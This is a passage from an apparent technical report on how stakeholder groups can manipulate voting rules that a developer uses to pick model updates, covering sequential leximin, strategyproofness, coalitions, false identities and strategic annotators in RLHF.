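That point about free-riding is fair, but it gives little reassurance to a developer whose panel and series are small enough for a group to test every possible report. Checking one free-ride in one round of a sequential rule is easy even in a long series. In all these cases, a small panel can easily do the computation but lacks information about the other ballots.

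### How often it pays in simulations

To measure the risk under sequential rules, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections, each with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. They placed voters and candidates at random in a square, keeping the voters in place for all 20 issues and drawing new candidates for each. A voter approved the nearest candidate and any other that was at most 20% farther away. For every voter and issue, they checked whether the voter could free-ride on that issue alone while everyone else was honest, and how doing so changed her satisfaction over the series.

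Lackner and colleagues define a voter's risk as the number of issues on which free-riding would hurt her, divided by the number on which it would either help or hurt. Averaged over voters with at least one such issue, the risk was 3.7% under sequential Proportional Approval Voting and 17.2% under sequential leximin, so free-riding helped on an average of 96.3% and 82.8% of these issues. The measure leaves out free-rides that neither helped nor hurt the voter, and the paper does not report how common those were. In a poster on the same work, they report that up to 20% of free-riding leads to a worse outcome in some settings.

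They conclude that the risk is considerable and makes free-riding less tempting. But the odds are still good for a group that doesn't mind some risk. If every gain and every loss amounts to one update, a voter who picks one of these issues at random to free-ride on gains an average of about 0.66 of an update under sequential leximin and 0.93 under sequential Proportional Approval Voting.

The true risk may be higher than 17.2%, because the simulations count only cases in which the popular candidate still wins. They exclude the added danger to a voter who wrongly expects it to win, or whose neighbours also withhold approval. However, a voter who could predict the whole series would avoid the harmful cases.

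Under rules closer to leximin, more voters had a chance to gain by free-riding, and more had a chance to lose by it. Further simulations suggested that adding voters reduces both numbers, because a single ballot is less likely to matter, while adding issues increases both, because the effects have longer to appear. Changing the number of candidates made little difference. This suggests that a small panel voting on many updates has the most opportunities to free-ride. Free-riding may also be easiest to notice in such a panel. Lackner and colleagues point out that members of a small group may recognize free-riding and hold it against the person responsible. A nurses' association, for example, would have to explain why it opposed a fix its own members had been asking for.

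## Feedback collected one round at a time

The 2024 theorem of Elkind and colleagues assumes that the developer has every ballot for every round before it ships anything. Few developers can work that way, because the fourth update usually doesn't exist when the first one ships. A developer that decides each round in turn can't run the priority max-min rule or leximin as defined so far, and the theorem doesn't apply.

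### The cost of planning every round

Even a developer with a fixed roadmap might prefer to go round by round, because max-min selection is hard to compute. Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete by encoding a well-known hard problem about networks, that of deciding whether some $k$ of a network's $s$ points touch every link. Each point becomes a round and each link becomes a group. In the round for a given point, the groups for all its links approve the same candidate, so one choice satisfies them all. Another $s-k$ groups each want something that nobody else wants, so satisfying them takes $s-k$ rounds and leaves only $k$ for the links.

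The problem is much easier with few groups. For a max-min rule, two candidates in a round are interchangeable if the same groups approve them. With three groups, there are therefore only seven kinds of candidate that anyone approves, and at most 128 kinds of round. Elkind and colleagues use this to write the problem as an integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each unknown counts how often the developer picks a given kind of candidate in a given kind of round, so the number of unknowns has a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

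Three associations voting on weekly updates for a year would be a small problem in this form, whereas an exhaustive search would mean checking more than $10^{24}$ sequences. To find the priority rule's choice, the developer can solve the program once for the lowest satisfaction and then once for each group in order, holding the earlier results fixed. But the maximum number of kinds of round rises to 32,768 with four groups and to about two billion with five.

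### Sequential leximin as a weighted vote

Under sequential leximin, the developer works out how each candidate would change the groups' records so far, sorts the resulting records from lowest to highest, and ships the candidate with the best sorted list. Kahana and Hazon call this *online leximin*. Unlike the offline rule, it is easy to compute.

It also has a simpler description. Each approval from a group with the lowest record moves one group off the bottom, so the developer first compares candidates by how many of those groups approve them. If two candidates tie, it compares their approvals among the groups with the next-lowest record, and so on. A weighted count gives the same result. With $n$ groups, let a group with $s$ recorded successes have the weight

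$$w(s) = (n+1)^{-s},$$

and ship the candidate whose supporters have the greatest total weight. At most $n-1$ groups can have more successes than a given group, and each of them has at most $1/(n+1)$ of its weight. Together they weigh less than it does, so one extra approval from a less satisfied group outweighs any number from more satisfied ones.

With three groups, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. They fall much more slowly under Perpetual PAV, the round-by-round version of Proportional Approval Voting, where a group with $s$ successes has weight $1/(s+1)$. Lackner and Jan Maly compare many such rules in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* (2021). One of their tests is whether adding a round in which everyone agrees on a single candidate leaves the outcomes of all other rounds unchanged. If it doesn't, whoever sets the agenda can manipulate those outcomes by adding such rounds.

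Sequential leximin passes this test because a unanimous round divides every group's weight by the same number, but Perpetual PAV fails it. Suppose the nurses have no successes and the teachers have one, so the nurses have twice the weight. After nine bug fixes that everyone wants, the weights are 1/10 and 1/11, and the nurses have almost no priority left.

### How fair leximin is without foresight

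In the example with 100 groups and four rounds, a developer using sequential leximin ships a, b, c and then a again, which is as good as the offline leximin result. The developer doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance. If it stopped after two, it would have shipped a and b, which is also the offline result for two rounds.

Sequential leximin can't always make the lowest satisfaction as high as possible, and neither can any other online rule. Kahana and Hazon show this with four groups and two rounds, where each group accepts exactly one of two candidates, a or b, in each round. In round one, groups 1 and 2 want a, while groups 3 and 4 want b. In round two, either only group 1 wants a or only group 4 wants b. The only way to satisfy every group at least once is to choose a then b in the first case, and b then a in the second. The developer must make its round-one choice before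 it knows which case it faces. Sequential leximin is therefore not a max-min rule, and proofs about max-min rules don't automatically cover it.

With complete ballots, it does guarantee every group at least $\lfloor \ell/n \rfloor$ successes in $\ell$ rounds. When there are two candidates and each group accepts one of them, this follows from a theorem of Kahana and Hazon. A short argument that is not in their paper extends the guarantee to any number of candidates. When a group loses a round, some other group with no more successes so far must approve the winner, since otherwise the losing group's candidate would have had more weight. Until the losing group reaches $s+1$ successes, each of the other $n-1$ groups can do this at most $s+1$ times. The group therefore loses at most $(n-1)(s+1)$ rounds before then, and must have $s+1$ successes by round $n(s+1)$. For example, three associations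 voting on twelve updates are each guaranteed at least four successes, whatever the others report.

These successes may be unevenly spaced. Suppose the nurses and programmers disagree for 20 rounds while the teachers honestly accept either side's candidate. The teachers then have 20 successes and the others have ten each. If the nurses and programmers then agree with each other but not with the teachers, the teachers lose the next eleven rounds. Lackner and Maly prove that such dry spells can be arbitrarily long under any weighted rule in which a group's weight depends only on how often it has won. They contrast this with *Perpetual Reset*, which adds 1 to a group's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after each win. With $n$ groups, no group can then lose $2n-2$ rounds in a row, so the longest possible dry spell with three groups is three rounds.

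No online rule can guarantee some other forms of fairness. Kahana and Hazon prove that if groups can give any numerical scores, no online rule can guarantee each group even a fixed fraction of the value it could secure by taking turns. Gafni and Golan (2024), in *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting*, study a more demanding standard for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose one participant divides the decisions into as many bundles as there are participants, and an adversary assigns each participant one bundle to decide. The standard requires that the participant who divided the decisions do at least as well as this procedure would allow. A simple online rule meets the standard for three participants: for each split of opinion, the majority wins the first two times it occurs and the minority wins the third. Gafni and Golan prove that no online rule can meet the standard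 for seven or more participants.

### Why lying never pays within the round

A rule is *online strategyproof* if no group can gain within the current round by misreporting in that round, with the earlier rounds and the other groups' current ballots held fixed. Borodin and Lueger prove that every weighted approval rule, including sequential leximin, has this property.

The proof uses the fact that if a group withdraws its approval from a losing candidate, the winner stays the same. In a weighted count, this holds because only the loser's total falls. So if a group adds an approval, either the winner stays the same or the newly approved candidate wins.

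Now suppose the nurses dislike the candidate that would win if they were honest. They can turn their honest ballot into any false one by adding candidates they dislike and removing candidates they like, one at a time. Each addition either leaves the winner unchanged or replaces it with another candidate they dislike. Each removal leaves the winner unchanged, because the removed candidate wasn't winning. Whatever they report, they end the round with an update they dislike.

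Borodin and Lueger break ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Breaking ties by group number also works, because it has the same effect as giving lower-numbered groups a tiny extra weight.

Under sequential leximin, a lie can therefore help a group only by preserving its priority for later rounds, so honesty is always at least as good as lying in the last round. Lying can be better in the next-to-last round, as the bug-fix example shows. All three groups want a in round one. If the nurses claim to want only c, a still wins, but the teachers' and programmers' weights each drop to 1/4 while the nurses keep a weight of 1. The nurses then outweigh the other two groups combined and can decide round two alone.

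The nurses need less information to be sure of gaining from the lie here than under an offline rule, where they had to know how the others would vote in both rounds. They need to know only that the teachers and programmers both approve a in round one, whatever the others want after that. A successful free-ride in the next-to-last round can never backfire, because its only effect is to give the free-rider more weight in the last round. Earlier free-rides can backfire, as the five-group example showed.

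Borodin and Lueger argue that online strategyproofness is a reasonable standard when the future is very uncertain or when voters care mainly about the present. Either condition may describe a user who rates only one release, but neither fits an association well if it expects to vote on every update for years.

### Loads and budgets

The Method of Equal Shares, described earlier, and *Perpetual Phragmén* are online strategyproof for the same reason as the weighted rules. The Method of Equal Shares tracks how much of its budget of 1 each group has left. Perpetual Phragmén tracks each group's load, and each shipped update adds 1 to the total load of its supporters. In each round, the developer looks at every set of groups that agree on some candidate and calculates the average load the set would have after taking on one more unit. It ships the candidate of the set with the lowest average, and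 that average becomes the load of each group in the set. A group with a low load has had less than its share, and its low load makes it easier for it to win.

The table applies all three rules to the bug-fix example. It lists the records of the teachers, nurses and programmers, in that order, after round one.

| Rule | What it records | All honest | Nurses withhold | Round two if nurses withhold |
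|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential leximin | weight | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1, 1/4 | b wins |
| Perpetual Phragmén | load | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | b wins |
| Equal Shares | budget left | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1, 1/4 | nobody can pay |

Under Perpetual Phragmén, if the nurses are honest, round two is a three-way tie because each group would carry a load of 4/3 if it won alone. If the nurses withhold their support in round one, they would carry a load of only 1 if they won round two, compared with 3/2 for either of the other groups, so b wins.

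The same lie doesn't work under the Method of Equal Shares because each update costs 3/2, more than the nurses' whole budget. This is only because the series is short, since in the earlier four-round example a group saved enough by withholding to buy an extra update.

The Method of Equal Shares is also less convenient for a developer because it requires the number of rounds in advance and can leave a round without a winner. Borodin and Lueger's proof assumes that the rule stops when nobody can pay. They leave open whether a developer could add a backup rule for the remaining rounds without losing online strategyproofness.

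### What one liar can cost its allies

Borodin and Lueger use the term *price of manipulability* for the damage that strategic ballots do to representation guarantees. As the previous section explained, a single liar can't break their weakest guarantee, that any large enough set of like-minded groups gets at least one winner that a member approves. They prove this guarantee for a rule that ignores every group after its first success. The proof also works for sequential leximin, because both rules give priority to the groups that have had no success.

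If ballots are complete and there are at least as many rounds as groups, the guarantee holds even when several groups lie, provided that each of them gains by lying. Every honest group is then entitled to a success without needing allies.

The stronger, proportional guarantee, which Perpetual Phragmén meets, is more fragile. If the groups in a set $G$ agree on some candidate in $k$ rounds, it promises that at least

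$$\left\lfloor \frac{k\,|G|}{n} \right\rfloor$$

winners will each have the approval of at least one member. Suppose there are four groups and 40 rounds, and the nurses and teachers agree every time. Together they are entitled to 20 rounds. If the nurses lie in a way that hides the agreement, the teachers are entitled only to the ten that any single group would get. The difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

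Borodin and Lueger's proof shows only that the guarantee can shrink this much. It doesn't give an example in which a set actually loses those rounds, and they say it is unclear whether any rule causes a loss this large.

Sequential leximin has fewer guarantees to lose here because it doesn't provide the stronger one. Over twelve rounds in the 100-group example, that guarantee would entitle the 66 like-minded groups to seven updates, but sequential leximin gives them four.

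### Taking turns

*Temporal Serial Dictator*, a much simpler online rule, is fully strategyproof. The groups take turns in a fixed order, and the developer ships any candidate that the current group approves. A group's ballot matters only on its own turn, when an honest ballot guarantees it an update it likes.

The rule can be very unrepresentative over a short series. In the 100-group example, the first four groups in the order determine all four updates. If they all belong to the 66, the developer ships a every time. Borodin and Lueger show that even half the groups, all in agreement, can end up with nothing after two rounds.

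Over a long enough series, however, the rule comes arbitrarily close to the stronger guarantee, because every group gets one turn per cycle and a set of ten groups therefore gets ten. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with complete ballots, the rule meets an even stronger guarantee whenever the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of groups.

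The rule as stated may ship a even if the nurses accept both a and b on their turn and everyone else wants b. The developer could reduce this waste, which is the rule's main one, by shipping whichever of the nurses' accepted candidates has the most approvals overall. The rule would remain strategyproof, because the nurses would still be sure to get an update they like, and the others would be voting by majority rule on a shortlist they can't influence. Borodin and Lueger's paper does not include this refinement.

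For three associations and twelve updates, taking turns guarantees each association four successes, the same as sequential leximin, and gives none of them a reason to lie. But it doesn't compensate associations that have been satisfied less often. If the teachers like almost everything the other two choose, they still get their own four turns, while sequential leximin would give priority to the others. To do this, the developer must keep a record of who has been satisfied, and the associations can then gain by distorting that record.

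### Obvious lies after a visible history

NOM is a test for participants who report once and, as Troyan describes them, know only the range of outcomes each report can lead to. If the developer publishes the results of each round, that range narrows as the series goes on. A natural extension is to apply the test again before every round. A false report is then obvious if it raises the group's best or worst case over the remaining rounds, given the records so far and everything the others might still report.

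Existing theory covers related cases but doesn't settle this one. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, extend NOM to mechanisms in which participants don't report everything at once. They identify two settings in which such mechanisms can achieve no more than one-shot reports. In one, a single number describes each participant's preferences, and in the other, there are only two participants, one of whom has just two possible values. Ballots over many rounds generally fit neither. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, study people who plan only some of their future moves and revise their plans as they go. Their standards require the recommended move to be clearly better whatever happens beyond the planning horizon. This is much stricter than NOM, but the idea of a horizon is useful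 here because nurses who look only at the current round have no reason to lie under sequential leximin, while those who look one round further may have one.

The smallest interesting case has two groups and two rounds. Suppose the nurses and teachers vote under sequential leximin with complete ballots. Each round has three candidates, and ties go to the teachers. The nurses accept only candidate a in round one and only candidate b in round two.

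No lie can help after round one, because only the last round remains, so only lies in round one need checking. If the nurses are honest and the teachers also approve a, a wins, and the nurses may lose a tie in round two. If the teachers don't approve a, the nurses lose round one but have priority in round two. Honesty therefore gives the nurses at least 1 and at most 2.

A lie would be obvious only if it guaranteed the nurses 2, and no lie does. Any complete ballot names some candidate, and the teachers might approve only that one. That candidate would then win, both groups would have a record of 1, and the teachers could win round two on the tie-break. The same holds whatever the nurses accept and whichever group wins ties. In this small case, sequential leximin is NOM at the start and remains so after the round-one results are public.

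This result depends on complete ballots. Suppose either group may leave a ballot blank, ties go to the nurses, and the nurses find everything in round one acceptable. If the nurses vote honestly and the teachers leave round one blank, the teachers have priority in round two and the nurses may finish with 1. If the nurses instead leave round one blank, they are certain of 2, as they were under the offline rules.

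Seeing ballots from the current round is a bigger problem than seeing past results. This example returns to complete ballots, with ties going to the teachers, but now the developer displays ballots as they arrive and the teachers vote first. The table gives the nurses' worst and best true satisfaction if they are honest and if they claim to want only b in round one.

| What the nurses know when they vote in round one | Honest: worst, best | Claim to want only b: worst, best |
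|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the teachers' ballot | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| The teachers approve only a | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

When the nurses don't know what the teachers approve, the lie could leave them with no updates they like. When they can see that the teachers approve only update *a*, the same lie guarantees them two. They falsely report that they disagree with the teachers and lose the tie, so *a* is selected, which they like. They then have priority in round two.

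Part of the two-group result holds for any number of groups and rounds if ties go to the lower-numbered group. At any point in the series, a group that fixes its remaining ballots in advance can't raise its worst case just by withholding approvals, as long as it leaves no ballot blank. The swap that proves the offline theorem works here too, because it leaves all the records as they would have been and the group no better off. The argument doesn't cover false approvals. With three or more groups, it seems to be open whether false approvals could become an obvious manipulation partway through a series.

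A developer that uses sequential leximin therefore has good reason to keep each round's ballots sealed until the round closes, even if it publishes them afterwards. Sealing them helps less if the teachers have approved the same kind of update in every past round, because the nurses can then guess the teachers' ballot.

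## Stakeholders who know the likely votes or act together

Sealed ballots prevent groups from reading each other's votes, but groups can still guess the votes or tell each other how they will vote. NOM assumes that each group acts alone and knows nothing about the other ballots, an assumption that is hard to defend for three associations that have voted together all year.

### One published poll

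Suppose the teachers, nurses and programmers (groups 1, 2 and 3) vote over two rounds under sequential leximin, with complete ballots, three candidates and ties going to the lower-numbered group. The nurses accept only a in round one and only b in round two, but they are considering claiming to accept only c in round one. The table gives their worst and best true satisfaction, depending on what they learned from a poll before voting.

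| What the nurses know about round one | Honest: worst, best | Claim to want only c: worst, best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Update a is in the lead | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| The other two groups will approve only a | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the last row, the nurses can free-ride as in the bug-fix example. Update a ships without their support, which leaves them with enough priority to decide round two. If they are honest, the other two groups can outvote them in that round. Free-riding would be risky without the poll, but the poll makes it an obvious manipulation.

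Knowing only that a is in the lead isn't enough, because the lead might depend on the nurses' own vote. If the programmers are for a, the teachers are for b, and the nurses name c, the three-way tie goes to the teachers, and the nurses may lose both rounds. The choice of decoy also matters, because naming c makes it win if both of the other groups would accept both a and c.

But a poll isn't binding, and the programmers can read it too. If they also withhold, a may not ship at all, as in the earlier case of two free-riders. So the guarantee of 2 holds only if the others vote as they told the pollster they would.

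### How much a manipulator has to know

In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) represent a voter's knowledge as an information set, which contains every combination of the other voters' ballots that she considers possible. Her information can take any form, such as a poll or a rumour. A *dominating manipulation* is a lie that is safe given that information.

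Conitzer, Walsh and Xia prove that when a voter knows nothing about the other votes, many familiar rules allow no dominating manipulation. These include the Borda count and every rule that elects any candidate who beats each of the others head to head. With full information, a rule is immune to dominating manipulation exactly when it is strategyproof, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. With partial information, finding a dominating manipulation is NP-hard for most of the rules they study, even when the voter is unsure of only a few comparisons in each ballot. They conclude that limiting information is a promising defence.

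They also remark that most rules are immune if the voter knows only the current winner. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, reach a different conclusion because their poll includes the voter's own honest ballot. Suppose a voter prefers c to a and a to b, and a plurality poll puts b first even with her vote for c. If she switches to a, the winner will be either a or b, so the switch can't hurt her and might help. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that announcing the winner is enough to allow a safe lie under a large class of scoring rules with at least three candidates and four voters. In the earlier example, the nurses like the announced winner, so lying could give them a worse result.

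Reijngoud and Endriss also show that a more detailed poll never makes a manipulable rule immune. The same holds for obvious lies. If a lie has a better worst case than an honest ballot, some combination of the other ballots produces the honest ballot's worst result. A more detailed poll of that combination leaves the honest ballot's worst case unchanged and cannot lower the lie's. A similar argument covers the best case.

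Other research measures how many ballots a voter must know before a lie becomes safe. Yoshimura shows that for a broad class of rules that use only voters' favourites and treat all voters alike, there is always some situation in which knowing half the ballots, rounded up, is enough. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) finds a much lower threshold for free-riding when Proportional Approval Voting elects a committee. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, knowing $\lceil n/k \rceil$ ballots is enough. For 100 voters and ten seats, that is ten ballots, and a voter who knows eight or fewer has no safe way to free-ride.

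They can raise the second figure by making a voter's later successes count for more. If the $j$-th approved winner scores $d/(j+d-1)$ instead of $1/j$, with $d=2$, a voter who knows 14 ballots still can't free-ride safely. But a like-minded bloc may then need twice as many members to be sure of any representation.

These numbers don't carry over to separate rounds, because committee seats all come from one pool of candidates. For sequential leximin, a direct calculation shows how many known votes are enough in the next-to-last round, where a successful free-ride can't backfire. If 100 groups have equal records, a group that knows that 51 others will approve only a can safely withhold its own approval. But if only five groups, including the nurses, share the lowest record, it is enough for the nurses to know that three of the other four will approve only a. Those three outweigh the nurses,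 the one unknown group at the bottom and all 95 better-off groups together. Leximin concentrates influence in a few groups, which also makes it easier to learn the votes that matter.

Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, apply the best-case and worst-case test to someone who knows her own circle's reports but not outsiders'. The condition is equivalent to strategyproofness when everyone is in one circle and to ordinary non-obvious manipulability when everyone is alone. Their theorems are about people trading houses, but the condition also fits an association that knows some of the other associations' plans.

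### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Hiding the tallies keeps the nurses in the first two rows of the table, where withholding is risky. It doesn't prevent lies that need no information, such as the blank ballot under a max-min rule. Even without the tallies, a group can also predict support for an update that fixes a fault that annoys all the users.

The main drawback of secrecy is that nobody outside the company can check the result. Under sequential leximin, the winner depends on every group's record, so a group that sees only the winners has to trust the developer's arithmetic. Secrecy can also lead to a worse outcome, because groups that can't see each other's plans may all withhold approval from the same fix.

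A developer could announce only the winners during the series and publish all the ballots at the end. The groups could then check every result, but too late to change an update that shipped by mistake. Publishing the ballots after each round would let the groups catch mistakes sooner, but it would also give them more information for predicting the next round.

### Obvious manipulation by a coalition

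The literature calls joint lies "group manipulations", but each group here has one ballot, so this report uses *coalition* for several groups acting together. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, November 2026) and *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, November 2026) independently extend NOM to coalitions.

Let $T$ be the set of outcomes that are possible when the coalition is honest, and $F$ the set that are possible under a joint lie. In the version of Arribillaga and colleagues, the lie is obvious if either of these holds:

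- some outcome in $T$ is worse for every member than every outcome in $F$;
- some outcome in $F$ is better for every member than every outcome in $T$.

Doi and colleagues allow for members who are indifferent between outcomes by requiring only that no member lose and at least one gain in these comparisons. The two versions are equivalent when nobody is ever indifferent, but a group in the developer's model is indifferent between any two sequences that give it the same number of successes.

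In a two-round example, the nurses want only b each time and the programmers want only c. If they vote honestly and the teachers want a both times, majority rule with alphabetical tie-breaking ships a twice. If the nurses and programmers instead agree to approve only b in round one and only c in round two, they have two of the three votes each time, so each group is guaranteed its choice once whatever the teachers do. This is an obvious manipulation under both definitions, although majority rule is strategyproof for any group acting alone.

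Under the priority max-min rule with the teachers in first place, honesty can again leave both allies with nothing. The same joint ballots ensure that b ships in round one or c in round two, so one ally is certain to gain, but neither can know which. This manipulation is obvious under Doi and colleagues' definition but not under Arribillaga and colleagues'.

The trade also depends on trust. Both definitions assume that the members commit to a joint report, but if the developer collects ballots round by round, the nurses can take b in round one and then break the deal. Sealed ballots make this easier because the programmers can't check how the nurses voted.

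### Which theorems carry over

Arribillaga and colleagues' main theorems are mostly negative. With at least three alternatives, a rule that depends only on voters' first choices and allows every alternative to win is immune to obvious manipulation by coalitions only if it is dictatorial. With at least three voters and at least three alternatives, rules that elect any alternative a strict majority ranks first are not immune either. The only exception is with exactly four voters and three alternatives, where the Borda count is immune.

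The proof for majorities uses a cycle. In the simplest case, three equal blocs of voters rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab. Whichever alternative wins, two of the blocs prefer the same other alternative and have enough votes to make it win. A coalition smaller than half the electorate has no obvious manipulation under these rules, because the other voters can produce any result, whatever the coalition reports.

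These impossibility theorems assume that a voter may rank the outcomes in any strict order. Approval over rounds allows a much narrower range of preferences. With three candidates in each of four rounds, there are 81 possible sequences, but a group's satisfaction takes at most five values, so many of them must tie. The theorems therefore don't show that a max-min rule must fail.

Two other results do carry over. The argument about small coalitions works for majority rule in every round, since more than half the groups can force any sequence. A general theorem of Doi and colleagues also applies. It states that a joint lie is obvious exactly when the coalition can recognize it as profitable from the range of outcomes alone, provided the outsiders have at least as many possible reports as there are outcomes the coalition can tell apart. This condition holds with complete ballots and three candidates,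 because one outsider has $7^\ell$ possible reports over $\ell$ rounds and there are only $3^\ell$ sequences.

Max-min rules don't withstand coalitions, as a small example shows. Suppose four regional nurses' associations always want a, the teachers always want b, and there are four rounds with no other candidates. If everyone votes honestly, a and b win two rounds each. Suppose instead that the nurses' associations agree that each will name b in a different round and a in the other three. The table shows the outcome for each number of rounds b could win.

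| Rounds won by b | Recorded satisfaction of the four allies | Teachers | True satisfaction of each ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

Leximin ships b once, because shipping it again would leave two associations with a recorded satisfaction of 1. Each ally actually gets three updates it likes instead of two.

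The allies don't need to know the teachers' ballots. If the teachers accept a in at least one round, shipping a every time leaves at most one group below 3 on the ballots and no group at 0, which beats every sequence with two or more b's. The joint lie guarantees each ally at least three successes, while honest ballots can leave all of them with only two each. The lie is an obvious manipulation under both definitions, and every ballot is complete. The allies want the same thing, so none of them has a reason to break the agreement.

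The priority max-min rule fails in the same way if one of the allies is group 1, since the 2024 theorem's protection against a single group does not extend to coalitions. If the teachers are group 1, however, the allies' ballots lead the priority rule to ship b four times. The plan also fails under leximin if a second group always wants b. Leximin would then ship b twice, and the allies would gain nothing.

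### One stakeholder with several ballots

A stakeholder that can register more than once doesn't need allies to manipulate the outcome. If A always wants a and B always wants b, again over four rounds, every max-min rule gives each group its choice in two rounds when both are honest.

If the developer allows blank ballots, A can register as three groups. The first approves a only in round one, the second only in round two and the third only in round three, and each leaves its other ballots blank. B approves b every time. The sequence a, a, a, b is now the only one that gives all four registered groups a success, so every max-min rule must choose it, giving A three rounds and B one.

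Adding a fourth identity, for round four, can backfire on A. Every sequence then leaves someone with a satisfaction of 0, so the priority rule with B in first place ships b four times. Leximin would still give A at least three rounds.

Identical copies are much less useful. Three copies of A that all approve a in every round are equally satisfied, so they don't change the lowest satisfaction, and the four rounds still split evenly. With five rounds, one side must get an extra round. If A and B have one ballot each, leximin produces a tie and the numbering decides who gets it. With two copies of A, an extra a gives satisfactions of 2, 3, 3 and an extra b gives 2, 2, 3, so leximin chooses a. The copies' only effect is to give A the extra round. Under the priority rule, copies help mainly if the developer draws the numbering by lot, because A is then more likely to come first.

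Requiring complete ballots prevents the version of splitting that uses blanks, but not splitting in general. A can register as four groups and submit the ballots of the four nurses' associations. Leximin and sequential leximin then both give A three rounds out of four.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) draws the same distinction between copies and varied ballots. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by casting several identical ballots, and *strongly* so if nobody gains by casting several different ones either. The strong form implies strategyproofness and equal treatment of voters, but if voters may hold any preferences, only rules that ignore the ballots satisfy it. The paper also reports a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on yes-or-no decisions about several objects. If a rule is false-name-proof and strategyproof and can produce every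 combination of objects, it must select each object either whenever at least one voter supports it or only when all voters do.

### Verified identities, fixed groups and random panels

The developer has to limit false identities at registration, since few useful rules withstand them. *Safe Voting* (2020) mentions identifying and removing fakes as a way to keep their share low in online communities. Verification can show that a ballot comes from a real person or organisation, but not that the organisation is independent of the others. The four nurses' associations would pass any identity check, and their ballots do as much damage as four fake ones.

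The developer could instead fix the list of groups in advance, with one ballot for all nurses and one for all teachers. The regional associations would then have to agree on a shared ballot and would gain nothing by splitting. But whoever draws up the list decides a large part of the outcome. Under a max-min rule, two professions that share a ballot have half the protection they would have with separate ballots, and a stakeholder the developer overlooked has none.

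Random panels make coordinated splitting less reliable. Suppose A's three specialised identities submit their ballots before the developer draws the panel, and B is on it. Under leximin, A gets one round for each of its identities on the panel, so if only one is drawn, A gets one round instead of the two it would get honestly. The developer must draw the panel after the ballots are in, because otherwise the identities on the panel can adjust their plan. A random draw doesn't remove the advantage of having more registrations. If A holds 30 of 100 registrations, it can expect three seats on a panel of ten.

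Random panels also fit poorly with the purpose of a max-min rule. *Safe Voting* treats voting by a random set of people as a problem of statistical estimation, which suits a developer who wants to know what most groups think. But a max-min rule is meant to protect the worst-off, so it needs their votes. In the earlier example with 100 groups, a random panel of ten would have only a 10% chance of including the one group that accepts only c.

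Another approach is to make change harder. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that keep the status quo unless a supermajority wants to replace it. Requiring a large enough supermajority stops fake voters from forcing a change that the genuine voters oppose, and the genuine voters can still make changes as long as no more than a third of the electorate is fake. For a developer, this would mean keeping the current model unless most groups agree on an update. This protects everyone from large numbers of false ballots, but a small group that the current model serves badly would rarely find enough support to change it.

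## Strategic annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the voting model, groups judge finished updates, but much of the feedback that shapes a language model comes earlier, when annotators compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model on their answers. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Each annotator is again one group, but annotators don't cast ballots over a short list of candidate updates.

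### From comparisons to a policy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good examples. Annotators then see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer uses their picks to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

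$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

In the third step, the developer trains the model's *policy*, meaning its probability of giving each response, to get high scores without moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from choosing an update in two ways. First, a policy can give one response 70% of the time and another 30%, so the possible outcomes form a continuum. Second, strength of preference matters. An annotator picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Someone with a mild preference can therefore appear to have a strong one by answering more consistently, which an approval ballot doesn't allow.

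The standard approach with several annotators is to fit one reward model to all their comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the pooled data as the average probability that annotators prefer one response to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have reasons to misreport when pooling amounts to a Borda count, as it can, which scores a response by how many comparisons it wins.

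Suppose three annotators compare every pair of responses a, b and c. Two of them rank the responses a, b, c, and the third ranks them b, c, a. If everyone answers honestly, a and b tie for first place with four wins each. If one of the first two falsely claims to prefer c to b, b has only three wins, and a, that annotator's first choice, wins outright.

### One annotator and an irrelevant feature

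The most detailed study of such behavior is by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, a list of known features describes each response, and each annotator attaches a weight to each feature. Annotator $i$'s reward from response $a$ to prompt $s$ is the weighted sum

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

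where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta_i$ the weights. The length of the vector $\theta_i$ can't exceed a limit $B$.

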